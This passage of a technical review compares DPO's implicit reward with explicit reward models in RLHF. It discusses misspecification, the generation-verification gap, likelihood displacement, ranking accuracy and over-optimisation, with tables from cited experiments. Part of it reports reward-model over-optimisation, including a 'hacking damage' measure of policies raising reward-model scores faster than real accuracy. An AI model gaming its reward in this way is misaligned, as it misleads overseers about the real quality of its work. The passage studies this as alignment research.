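| Qwen3-0.6B | RewardBench 2, out-of-domain | −8.16 | −8.23 | −6.25 | 18.36 |

AuxDPO did best in seven of the eight rows, and its largest leads were on RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback. But the scores in this table come from the trained model's probabilities without the reference model, so they do not measure the implicit reward. *RM-Bench* found that the two measures can differ by more than ten points.

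Further runs varied the share of the model's parameters that could be trained. Accuracy generally rose with that share, but there was little gain beyond 75 per cent. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when only the last layer or a small add-on to it was trainable, as the theory predicts. However, AuxDPO also led in the results in the tables, which come from models with every parameter trainable.

It is uncertain why AuxDPO works when a model has far more parameters than training pairs, which Gopalan and colleagues note is usually the case. Over the training responses, the constraint on $\delta$ gives one equation per parameter, while each pair adds only two unknowns. If the gradients of the training responses are linearly independent, the only solution is $\delta=0$, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Small parameter changes can then produce any rewards on the training responses, so the extra variables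 have no mismatch to correct there.

The full constraint requires too much computation for large models. AuxDPO instead applies a penalty to one small batch at a time and uses another term to keep $\delta$ from shrinking to zero. The variables can then behave in ways the theory does not describe. For example, they can fit part of a pair's margin themselves, which weakens DPO's push on that pair. The improvement is large, but it is weak evidence that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores.

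### An explicit reward model can be misspecified too

The comparison with RLHF in the three-response example assumes that the explicit reward model can express the truth. If it could express only rewards of the form $(\alpha,-\alpha,0)$, it would learn the same wrong ranking from the same data. Shi and colleagues work out which method does better in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

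| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can express the optimal policy | Both reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| Language model cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

RLHF can outperform DPO when the language model is limited. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the model must again place the third's implicit reward halfway between those of the others. The first two are equally good in comparisons, so DPO gives them equal implicit rewards, which forces the third to have the same one. DPO therefore stays at its uniform starting point, with an expected true reward of 0.67. RLHF can move almost all the probability to one of the good responses. With $\beta=0.1$, its expected reward is about 0.89 even after subtracting the KL penalty. Online DPO, which uses fresh comparisons of the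 model's own responses, does not fix the problem in this example.

Shi and colleagues then move the halfway restriction from the language model to the explicit reward model. RLHF now learns a constant reward and stays at the uniform policy, while DPO finds the optimum. So limited capacity favours explicit rewards only if language models are more likely than reward models to lack the capacity they need.

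Shi and colleagues suggest one reason a language model might fail to express the true reward. An explicit reward model only has to score the finished response, whereas a language model has to choose each token according to how the response is likely to continue. Suppose a response can begin in two ways that the reference model finds equally likely, and that its reward is 1 if it ends well and 0 otherwise. The reference model ends well 90 per cent of the time after the first opening and 10 per cent after the second. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy chooses the first opening 68 per cent of the time. The language model therefore has to learn a preference between openings that is not in the true reward, and the size of that preference depends on how often the reference model ends well after each opening.

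DPO can also need more data for this reason. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses and $d$ features, in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of them. The optimal policy needs nearly all $d$, because the probability it gives the first token also depends on the reward for the second. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model fitted by searching for a small set of relevant features has an error of order $k\log d/n$. Any DPO estimator has an error of at least order $d/n$ once $n$ is around $d^2$ or more.

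The proof does not cover reward models as developers usually train them, because ordinary training does not search for a small set of features. That search is also impractical for large $d$. For a practical alternative, Shi and colleagues prove only a bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is no better than DPO's $d/n$ at those sample sizes. The theorem also concerns error on the pairs in the dataset, not on unseen responses.

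Their experiments are more directly relevant. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from SafeRLHF. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward outperformed the implicit one on both the "better" and "safer" labels. This fits the suggestion that small datasets put implicit rewards at a disadvantage. But every model ranked at least 85 per cent of its training pairs correctly, so neither kind of reward badly lacked the capacity to fit the training data.

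They also restricted the models directly. RLHF beat online DPO when the reward was exact and half of the language model's layers were frozen, but online DPO won when the reward model was poor and the language model was fully trainable.

### A condition that the derivation does not need

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF can fail when the model's capacity is too limited to express the true reward. Yang and colleagues propose a further condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, that the optimal RLHF policy must favour the chosen response, but the derivation does not need it.

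A single pair is enough to check this. Let the better response lead by one point of true reward, let $\beta$ be 0.1, and let the reference model make the worse response $e^{15}$ times as likely as the better one. The RLHF optimum multiplies the better response's relative odds by $e^{10}$. The worse response is then still $e^5$, or 148, times as likely, so the condition fails. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better response 73 per cent of the time, so the expected DPO loss at margin $m$ is

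$$-0.73\log\sigma(m)-0.27\log\sigma(-m)$$

The DPO loss has its minimum at $m=1$, which also multiplies the better response's odds by $e^{10}$. DPO and RLHF reach the same policy even though the condition does not hold.

The proof by Yang and colleagues is flawed because it treats labels inconsistently. They assume that votes split as the Bradley-Terry model predicts when showing that the methods agree if the condition holds, but that every vote goes to the chosen response when showing that the methods disagree if the condition fails. With one-sided votes, raising the margin always lowers the loss, regardless of which response the reference model favours.

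The condition is still useful for estimating how often even a perfect optimum would favour the worse response. Yang and colleagues found that it failed for 45.5 per cent of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and $\beta=0.1$. Their estimate uses very small reward differences, 0.02 on average, at which people would choose the better response only 50.5 per cent of the time. Larger differences would lower the failure rate, though perhaps not by much, because a reward difference of one point shifts the log-ratio of the two probabilities by only 10, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47.

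One proposed alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), requires larger margins than DPO does. On AlpacaEval, CPO's length-corrected win rate was 26.57 per cent and DPO's was 25.09. In a further test, the reference model was fine-tuned on rejected responses from 20 to 40 per cent of the data before preference training on the remaining pairs. CPO then scored 24.3 to 27.6 per cent and DPO 15.5 to 17.2. With an undamaged reference model, CPO scored 33.97 per cent under the same judge, so the damage lowered its score too. These results show that a bad starting point affects what a DPO model writes, but not that its implicit reward ranks responses wrongly.

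### How much error misspecification could explain

The proofs by Gopalan and colleagues describe small changes to the model, which require a large $\beta$. At DPO's usual value of 0.1, the changes are not small. The ranking in their example is still wrong at that value, because the implicit reward has the form $(\alpha,-\alpha,0)$ at every $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and almost all comparisons between responses 1 and 3, the model would produce response 1 almost every time. Its expected reward would return to about 1, but exact RLHF could reach almost 2.

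AuxDPO's link to RLHF depends more on the approximation. With $\beta=1$, the exact RLHF optimum in the example is close to $\theta=-1$, where the expected reward is 1.42. AuxDPO stops at $\theta=-0.5$, where the expected reward is 1.20.

A more serious objection is that the example's model has one parameter for three responses, while large models have thousands of parameters for every training response. Large models usually fit their training pairs well, as they did in Razin and colleagues' experiments. If the language model seriously lacked capacity, the implicit reward should also have been less accurate on new pairs from the same dataset, but Lin and colleagues found almost no gap there.

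A misspecified model can still fit the training pairs well. If the example had no comparisons involving response 2, the model could match the remaining votes perfectly with $\alpha=1$. All of its error would fall on the unseen response, which would get a reward of −1 instead of its true reward of 2. A more flexible model would not necessarily do better, because the data would then leave response 2's reward undetermined. The error on an unseen response depends on how the model links its reward to those of other responses. Misspecification means that these links can be wrong, but it does not determine which links a real language model has. The account based on shared tokens describes those links more specifically.

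If lack of capacity caused much of the gap between the two rewards on unfamiliar data, the gap should shrink as models grow. Lin and colleagues' results are mixed. The explicit reward's average lead on other datasets was 3.7 points for Gemma-2B and 1.4 for Gemma-7B, but 3.2 for Mistral-7B, a model about the same size as Gemma-7B. The theory's most distinctive prediction is that changing only how often each kind of pair appears can reverse a ranking. Gopalan and colleagues confirmed this in the three-response simulation but did not test it on a language model.

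## The view that generating is harder than judging

The probabilities used to compute an implicit reward also determine what the model writes, so a DPO model must learn both to judge responses and to generate them. An explicit reward model only has to judge, which is often easier. Checking a finished sudoku, for example, takes a minute or two, however long it took to solve. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap. According to the last of the six explanations, implicit rewards rank responses less accurately than explicit ones because a DPO model has to learn the harder task.

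### A conjecture changes its subject

The idea began as an explanation of why language models improve when a reward model, instead of people, labels their responses. In *RLHF Workflow* (May 2024), Dong, Xiong and colleagues conjectured that reward models usually generalise better than policies. As an example of how useful such labels can be, they cited a small reward model of 0.4 billion parameters that had helped train a much better chat model.

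In the same month, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar hypothesis in *D2PO* for cases where preference data are scarce. They compared ordinary DPO with a version that trained on the model's own responses, labelled by a fixed reward model. With 50,000 comparisons, the second version did better on all four of their artificial tasks. On one of them, which rewarded the number of different nouns in a short text, it scored 33.2 and DPO scored 12. A separately trained DPO model worked about as well as a standard reward model as the judge, so the separate judge did not need to be an explicit reward model.

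Lin and colleagues later cited Dong's conjecture as a possible reason for the implicit reward's lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. This changed the claim, because Dong and colleagues had compared how well one model judges with how well another writes, while Lin and colleagues were comparing two judges.

### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Gokul Swamy and colleagues developed the argument furthest in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They start by asking why two-stage training usually works better than DPO in practice. The reward model learns about preferences only from the comparisons, and the responses that the language model generates during reinforcement learning add no new human judgements. Two-stage training should therefore have no advantage over DPO, and their equivalence theorem proves that it has none under ideal conditions.

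Their answer is that the reward can be much simpler than the policy that maximises it. One of their examples is a maze, where a model can judge a route just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but has to pick the right direction at every cell to produce one.

Language models face the same problem, as in Shi and colleagues' example of a response with two possible openings. Take $\beta=1$ and, for simplicity, a reference model that finds all responses equally likely. If the text so far is $s$, the optimal policy's logit for the next token $a$ is, up to a constant,

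$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ starting with }s,a}\exp r(y)$$

The sum is over every possible way of finishing the response. An explicit reward model only has to learn $r$, which reinforcement learning then turns into a policy, whereas DPO has to learn $Q$ directly from the comparisons.

This alone does not give RLHF an advantage, because the reward model is usually as large as the language model and can represent just as many functions. Swamy and colleagues add the premise that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward, and the second stage can return only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the second stage is exact, RLHF gives the same result as fitting the comparisons directly within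 that smaller set of policies. The theorem assumes the restriction to simple rewards, so whether training really favors them has to be tested empirically.

### Experiments on summaries

To test the hypothesis, they trained Pythia models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The explicit reward model and the DPO model started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same comparisons. For online training, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and these formed a new pair for the DPO loss. The two methods thus shared a loss and differed only in their pairs. Swamy and colleagues report how often GPT-4o preferred the results to human-written summaries, in per cent:

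| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The reward model evidently learned something from the comparisons that DPO had missed. Further experiments count against some other explanations. Nearly tripling the online training set by adding prompts hardly changed the win rate, so the benefit of online training did not come simply from having more generated text. Online training also improved the DPO model when all the original comparisons were between the fine-tuned model's own summaries, so a wider range of data is unlikely to be the cause.

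Some evidence suggests that judging summaries is a simple task. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters chose the best of up to 25 summaries about as well as one with 6.9 billion, when the summaries were written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

If the hypothesis is right, the advantage of online training should also disappear when writing is no harder than judging. In one test of this, Swamy and colleagues asked for summaries of only two words, which leaves little to plan. DPO won 21.9 per cent of comparisons, and further online training raised this to 23.2 per cent. In another, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one that the model cannot see. Judging a summary by this score requires the hidden one, and a model with access to it could copy it. DPO scored 0.354 and online training 0.352.

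Both predictions came true, but both results have other possible explanations. The models generated their training summaries at a low temperature, which makes output less varied, so 25 two-word summaries of the same post probably included many duplicates and left the reward model few distinct summaries to rank. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model's input did not include the text that determined the score, so its labels were probably poor. Online training with poor labels should fail under almost any theory.

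Reducing the number of comparisons was less informative. Under the hypothesis, DPO needs more data, so the gap should close once there is enough. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points across the dataset sizes tested, but the researchers suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the best policy.

### The same argument applied to ranking

Swamy and colleagues also measured how accurately the rewards ranked held-out pairs of responses from the same dataset. The explicit reward did best, followed by a reward that used the trained model's log-probability without a reference model, and then by DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when the rewards were used to pick the best of many generated summaries. They also attribute this order to the difficulty of generation, because fitting an implicit reward to the comparisons means learning something as complicated as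 a policy.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* found the same gap with the same family of models and the same kind of summaries. However, the newer comparison by Swamy and colleagues used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ for the explicit reward and $3\times10^{-7}$ for the other two. They chose the lower rate because DPO performed better with it, but the best rate for generating need not be the best for judging. The difference in learning rates could therefore explain part of the gap in accuracy.

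Using a DPO model's own implicit reward to choose among its summaries raised the win rate, so the reward could pick out better summaries than the model typically wrote. This supports the premise that generating is harder than judging. The explicit reward was still clearly better at choosing.

A paper from an ICML 2025 workshop, *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, takes the argument in two further directions. It reports that producing good answers is generally harder than telling good from bad, and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective than to fit an explicit reward. It also blames the size of the vocabulary. DPO works through the probabilities of individual tokens, and most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, which makes learning inefficient. (The paper proposes a loss without the softmax as a remedy.)

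The capacity argument does not easily explain why models that fit their training pairs almost perfectly still rank new pairs worse, as the implicit rewards did in Razin and colleagues' chat experiments. The vocabulary argument seems more promising, but it does not depend much on generation being hard. Every comparison trains the single output vector of an explicit reward model, while a rare token's unembedding gets little useful training. This would hurt the implicit reward even if good answers were easy to write, and the argument is close to the view that implicit rewards depend too much on tokens.

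*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) raises the related objection that using one model for both generating and judging ties each token's reward to its probability, although likely tokens are not always good ones. This is only partly right, because the implicit reward depends only on how far a token's probability has moved from the reference model's.

### A judge that cannot write

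Razin and colleagues reply that a model's implicit reward can judge responses accurately even if the model hasn't learned to generate correct ones. They consider tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect, and call a reward a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Such a verifier has perfect ranking accuracy.

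They prove that such a verifier can exist even if the model hardly ever answers correctly. The proof constructs one from the reference model by multiplying the probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving the incorrect ones unchanged, and dividing everything by the new total $Z$. The implicit reward is then $\delta-\beta\log Z$ for every correct response and $-\beta\log Z$ for every incorrect one, so the margin is exactly $\delta$. Since $Z$ is greater than one, the total probability of correct responses grows by less than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

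Suppose the reference model answers correctly one time in a billion, and the required margin divided by $\beta$ is 2. The probability of a correct answer then rises by a factor of $e^2$, to about 7.4 in a billion. The implicit reward now ranks every pair correctly, but it would still take about 135 million samples, on average, to get a correct answer.

This may look like a trick, since a model that gives every correct answer a higher probability seems to need to know how to find them. Writing the construction out token by token shows why it does not. Let $v(s)$ be the chance that the reference model, continuing from the partial response $s$, ends with a correct answer, and let $c=e^{\delta/\beta}-1$. The new probability of the next token is

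$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{1+c\,v(s,a)}{1+c\,v(s)}$$

In the example, $c$ is 6.4. A first token that raises the chance of success tenfold, from one in a billion to ten in a billion, becomes only 1.00000006 times as likely, while a token near the end that turns an even chance into a certainty becomes 1.76 times as likely. Nearly all of the implicit reward can therefore come from the last few tokens, where judging the response is mostly a matter of checking what has already been written, and the model doesn't have to learn to make the hard early choices.

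But this depends on $\delta/\beta$ being small. A verifier with margin $\delta$ has to multiply the odds of a correct answer by at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so the construction is the most economical one possible, and at DPO's usual $\beta$ of 0.1 even modest margins are expensive:

| Margin $\delta$ | $\delta/\beta$ | Multiplier $e^{\delta/\beta}$ | Probability of a correct answer, from one in a billion |
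|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a billion |
| 1 | 10 | 22,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 485 million | 33 per cent |

In the last row, the promising first token becomes about four times as likely, so the model does need some ability to choose a good first token. The factor is constant in that it does not grow with the size of the problem. If the reference model's chance of success falls exponentially as problems get larger, no constant factor can make up for the decline. Razin and colleagues' formal corollary covers this case. For a problem of a given size, however, a verifier with a wide enough margin is also a good generator.

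### Finding and checking cycles

Razin and colleagues tested their reply on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Hamiltonian cycle in an arbitrary graph. Each prompt described a graph. The chosen response listed the graph's points in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that did not. The base model was Pythia-1B.

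| | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.993 | 0.980 |
| Correct cycles generated | 0 | not applicable |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, although its language model could not produce a single correct cycle, even for the graphs it was trained on. If harder generation necessarily made an implicit reward less accurate, it should have done so here.

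However, the task may suit implicit rewards unusually well. If a list of points is not a cycle, at least two neighbours in the list have no line between them in the graph. An implicit reward can penalise that wrong step where it occurs, as it may with a wrong symbol in code. Judging whether an essay is helpful can't be reduced to finding a wrong step in this way.

The experiment also does not show that the model was a verifier in the theorem's sense. The test compared correct cycles only with other orderings of the same points. The model could rank the correct cycles above all of those and still give a high reward to a list that visits one point twice, for example. It evidently put its probability on wrong answers of some kind, and the accuracy figures do not show how it would have ranked them.

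### Ranking accuracy and the quality of policies

The reply refutes the simple version of the argument, which holds that an implicit reward must judge badly whenever the model cannot write well. The test with reworded expressions of agreement strengthens the case, because the implicit reward was nearly always wrong and the explicit reward always right, even though any language model can easily write a sentence that expresses agreement. Yet there was no gap between the two rewards on a task where generation is extremely hard.

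The theorem leaves open a weaker version of this view, in which an implicit reward can learn to judge responses but needs more comparisons to do so. It shows that a suitable model exists, but not that DPO would find it or how much data that would take. Shi and colleagues' finding that explicit rewards outperform implicit ones as the dataset shrinks is consistent with this version, but it also fits the token-based account.

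Swamy and colleagues' main claim also still holds, because it concerns the quality of trained policies. A model that ranks Hamiltonian cycles almost perfectly but never writes one is useless as a policy, even though it judges well. Reinforcement learning could in principle use that judge to search for better answers, while DPO ends with the policy it has trained. Razin and colleagues accept that generation-verification gaps may explain why models trained with RLHF outperform those trained with DPO, and suggest that reliance on tokens could be another cause.

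Very short responses could help separate the two accounts. A one-token response requires no planning, so by Swamy and colleagues' reasoning the reward and the policy are equally hard to learn, and the explicit reward should lose its advantage. Razin and colleagues' theorem about unseen tokens implies that the explicit reward should keep its advantage on tokens that never occurred as responses in training. The two-word summaries come close to this test, but their published results are win rates, which do not measure how accurately either reward ranked unfamiliar words.

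## Whether falling likelihoods and wrong rankings are one failure

Squeezing and similar pairs explain why chosen responses lose probability. Reliance on tokens, limited capacity and the difficulty of generation explain why the implicit reward misranks unseen responses. A model can pass a ranking test while its chosen responses lose probability, or fail it while they gain probability, so these are separate failures, though papers often treat them as one. They are still connected, because harmful displacement always involves some wrong ranking, even if no test set contains the misranked pair.

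### Four combinations

Take the wine stain on the wool jumper again. The training pair prefers blotting to scrubbing. A test pair compares two unseen answers to the same prompt: dabbing, which is as good as blotting, and bleach, which ruins the jumper. The reference model gives each of these four answers a probability of 0.20 and leaves 0.20 for all other answers together. Training could end in any of these ways:

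| Outcome | Blot (chosen) | Scrub (rejected) | Dab (unseen) | Bleach (unseen) | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, test pair right | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Chosen falls, test pair right | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Chosen rises, test pair wrong | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chosen falls, test pair wrong | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

Blotting is three times as likely as scrubbing in every row, so with $\beta=0.1$ the margin is always 0.110 and the loss 0.640.

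The first row shows what DPO is supposed to achieve. In the second, the four named answers have one fifth of the probability they have in the first, which lowers each of their implicit rewards by 0.161 and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Real models behave this way too. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, trained on HH-RLHF, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses can both fall while the separation between them improves. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the average implicit reward kept favouring rewordings of the chosen responses as likelihoods fell.

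Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example belongs in the third row, because the response that wins most of the comparisons gains probability while the best response gets the lowest reward. The experiment with reworded expressions of agreement may belong there too, though one cannot tell from its accuracy figures whether the chosen answers gained probability. OLMo-1B is an example for the fourth row, because it briefly moved probability from "No" to "Yes" when Razin and colleagues trained it to prefer "No" over "Never".

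In the last column of the second row, the total probability of the other answers has risen from 0.20 to 0.84. If they all grew in proportion, each has an implicit reward of 0.144, against −0.120 for blotting. If they are bad answers, the reward wrongly ranks them above blotting, even though it ranks the test pair correctly.

Whenever a chosen response falls below its reference probability, some other response to that prompt must rise above its own and so get a higher implicit reward. Catastrophic displacement therefore always produces a wrong ranking too, because the worse responses that replaced the chosen one get higher implicit rewards than it does. A wrong ranking can also occur without catastrophic displacement, as the third row shows. Ordinary test sets can easily miss the connection because they contain responses written by people or other models, which may not include the ones that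 gained probability.

### Accuracy without the reference model

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) counts a pair as correct when the trained model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. It does not divide these probabilities by the reference model's, because a model generates text from its own probabilities and not from the ratio. By contrast, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes the sign of DPO's score difference as the model's decision about a pair.

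Most of the preference-trained models that Chen and colleagues tested scored below 60 per cent on common preference datasets. The table gives their results on AlpacaFarm, in per cent. Since chosen responses tend to be longer and long responses have lower probabilities, they also report length-corrected results. The "ideal" columns give the median accuracy that a perfectly optimised model would reach over a range of values of $\beta$.

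| Model | Accuracy | Ideal | Length-corrected accuracy | Length-corrected ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 42 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40 | 93 | 54 | 73 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40 | 99 | 53 | 97 |

They blame the reference model and DPO's inability to correct it. Let $c$ be the logarithm of how many times likelier the reference model finds the rejected response than the chosen one. The trained model reverses that order only if the margin reaches $\beta c$, which means that the loss on the pair must fall to

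$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $c=47$, the loss has to drop below 0.009 before the model favours the preferred response, but the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly as soon as the loss is below 0.693. Between those two values, the implicit reward is right and the model still favours the rejected response. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, the margins grew throughout, but fewer than 10 per cent of the training pairs that started in the wrong order had switched by the time the validation loss reached its minimum.

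The experiment and the theorem agree well, but the ideal accuracy is less certain. It depends on the share $\alpha$ of annotators who prefer the chosen response, because the optimum multiplies that response's relative odds by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. This factor is infinite when all annotators agree, so Chen and colleagues replace $\alpha=1$ with a number slightly below it. For $c=47$, one standard deviation in Yang and colleagues' data, $\alpha$ must exceed 0.99 for the optimum to favour the chosen response. With preferences as weak as Yang and colleagues assumed, the optimum would often favour the worse response, so the gap between real and ideal models could be much smaller than in the table.

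The paper does not establish that DPO's implicit reward fails to learn rankings. It also does not measure displacement, because halving the probabilities of both responses would not change their order.

### Quality as the model moves away

If wrong rankings and falling likelihoods were one failure, a single measurement should predict when a model's writing gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested several candidate measurements. It trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each. It then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

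As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. A curve that Gao and colleagues had found for explicit rewards fits the results well:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the exact form means little. Runs with a loose KL constraint often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then declined. The 1-billion-parameter model did worst, reaching high divergences and low win rates almost immediately.

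Under DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. Under IPO the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss did not predict the win rate any better.

As the likelihood of held-out chosen summaries fell, the win rate again rose first and then declined. The paper concludes that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even necessary for improvement. "Necessary" is too strong, because by the argument in *From r to Q*, the fall in these fine-tuned models is just another measure of distance from the reference model. The same rise and decline in win rate is therefore unsurprising.

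In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with larger models. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and used a reward model to compare the models' answers with those of other chatbots. Neither higher likelihoods for chosen responses nor wider likelihood gaps between chosen and rejected responses reliably improved the answers. Under DPO and IPO, very wide gaps were associated with worse answers after about 1,000 steps. A slightly lower likelihood tended to make the answers better and more varied.

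They found two better warning signs in the model's next-token probabilities. The first is a fall in entropy (how evenly probability is spread) among the ten most likely tokens while the chosen responses also become less likely. When this happens, other tokens are overtaking those of the chosen response, much as squeezing predicts. The second is a fall in the total probability of the most likely tokens, which makes the output more random. These changes move probability in different directions, so even the decline in quality may have more than one cause.

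Chen and colleagues found a relation between accuracy and quality, but only for part of training. In their Pythia-2.8B run, accuracy (by raw probability) and win rate rose together while the weights were close to their starting point. Later, the win rate fell even though accuracy and test loss kept improving. The other paper pooled many runs and measured accuracy by the implicit reward, which may be why it found no relation. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) also found that the win rate rose and then fell, over several passes through UltraFeedback with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Higher held-out losses went with better win rates, so stopping at the lowest held-out loss would not have picked the best model.

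These results are evidence against using held-out pairs to detect a decline in quality. The implicit reward could still be at fault, because it could rank other writers' responses correctly and yet overrate the model's own current responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports one measurement on the models' own samples, where the implicit reward tracked response length much more closely in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones.

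### Familiar responses, unreliable rewards

How far DPO moves a model away from familiar text depends on the settings. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured the drift in a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens and adds a supervised term. The KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.022 to 0.083 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token as the reward margin grew from about 1 to 5, then stayed at 0.082 as the margin rose to about 7. The margin can evidently keep growing after the drift levels off. However, the measurement used the correct answers to a single extraction task, where drift may be smaller than in the model's own output.

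Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied generated responses in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, and three explicit reward models on UltraFeedback. They measured how unfamiliar a response was by comparing its hidden representation in a reward model with the average representation of the UltraFeedback data. They then trained each policy further to increase the average score of the three reward models, and tracked "hacking damage", the accumulated amount by which relative gains in that score exceeded relative gains in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems.

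| $\beta$ | Distance from the training data | Disagreement among reward models | Hacking damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | not stated | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The policies with a higher $\beta$ stayed closer to the reward models' training data, as expected from a stronger penalty on drift. (The paper's introduction and conclusion state the opposite, but its measurements clearly show this.) Yet the reward models disagreed more about these policies' responses, and the later training did more damage. If this result holds up, a response can be close to the training data on average and still get an unreliable reward, so preventing drift would not be enough to prevent wrong rankings.

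The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from only three policies, whose results would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The proposed cause is that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's output less varied, but entropy was almost the same for all three policies, and the paper's proof implies that entropy should increase with $\beta$. The experiment also concerns explicit rewards and compares DPO policies only with one another, all at values of $\beta$ well above the usual 0.1.

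### When one failure feeds the other

In ordinary DPO the labels are fixed, so a wrong implicit reward on an unseen response can't affect the training data. Iterative training can add such errors to the data if the model labels its own responses. When the implicit reward ranks the worse of two new responses higher, that ranking becomes a training label, and the next round directly raises the probability of the worse response.

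Displacement makes such mistakes more likely. In the second row of the opening table, the model produces one of the "other" answers 84 per cent of the time. These answers also have the highest implicit reward, because their probability rose the most relative to the reference model. If the model samples several responses and labels them, it will mostly draw these answers and will rank them above blotting whenever both come up. The next round of DPO then makes them even more likely. A separate reward model would not score an answer higher merely because it had become more likely, which may partly explain why explicit labels helped more than implicit ones in Lin and colleagues' iterative runs.

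*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) warns of a related problem in personalised writing, where ranked pairs are rare and methods build their own by treating the most likely response as chosen and the least likely as rejected. Training on these pairs can improve the objective while making the writing worse. Chen and colleagues also expect poor rankings to cause harmful feedback loops when models judge their own answers. Neither paper separates the effects of displacement from those of ordinary ranking errors.

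### Measuring both at once

A suitable experiment would have to rank responses that the trained model writes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about attempts to remove a bias, such as a preference for long answers, from a reward. Even testers who know the true reward cannot tell from any score on a fixed set of test responses whether an attempt worked or instead shifted the bias elsewhere or made the results worse. They can tell if they add responses from the newly trained policy and track several features of them. In the paper's example, a length penalty shortened a Llama model's answers as intended but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

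Researchers could train an implicit reward with DPO and an explicit reward on the same preference pairs, saving checkpoints at regular intervals. At each checkpoint, they would record the log-probabilities of the chosen responses. They would also sample new answers to the training prompts from the reference model and the current DPO model, and add rewordings of the chosen responses. People or an independent model would compare each new answer and rewording with the chosen response. The researchers would then use both rewards to rank these newly judged pairs.

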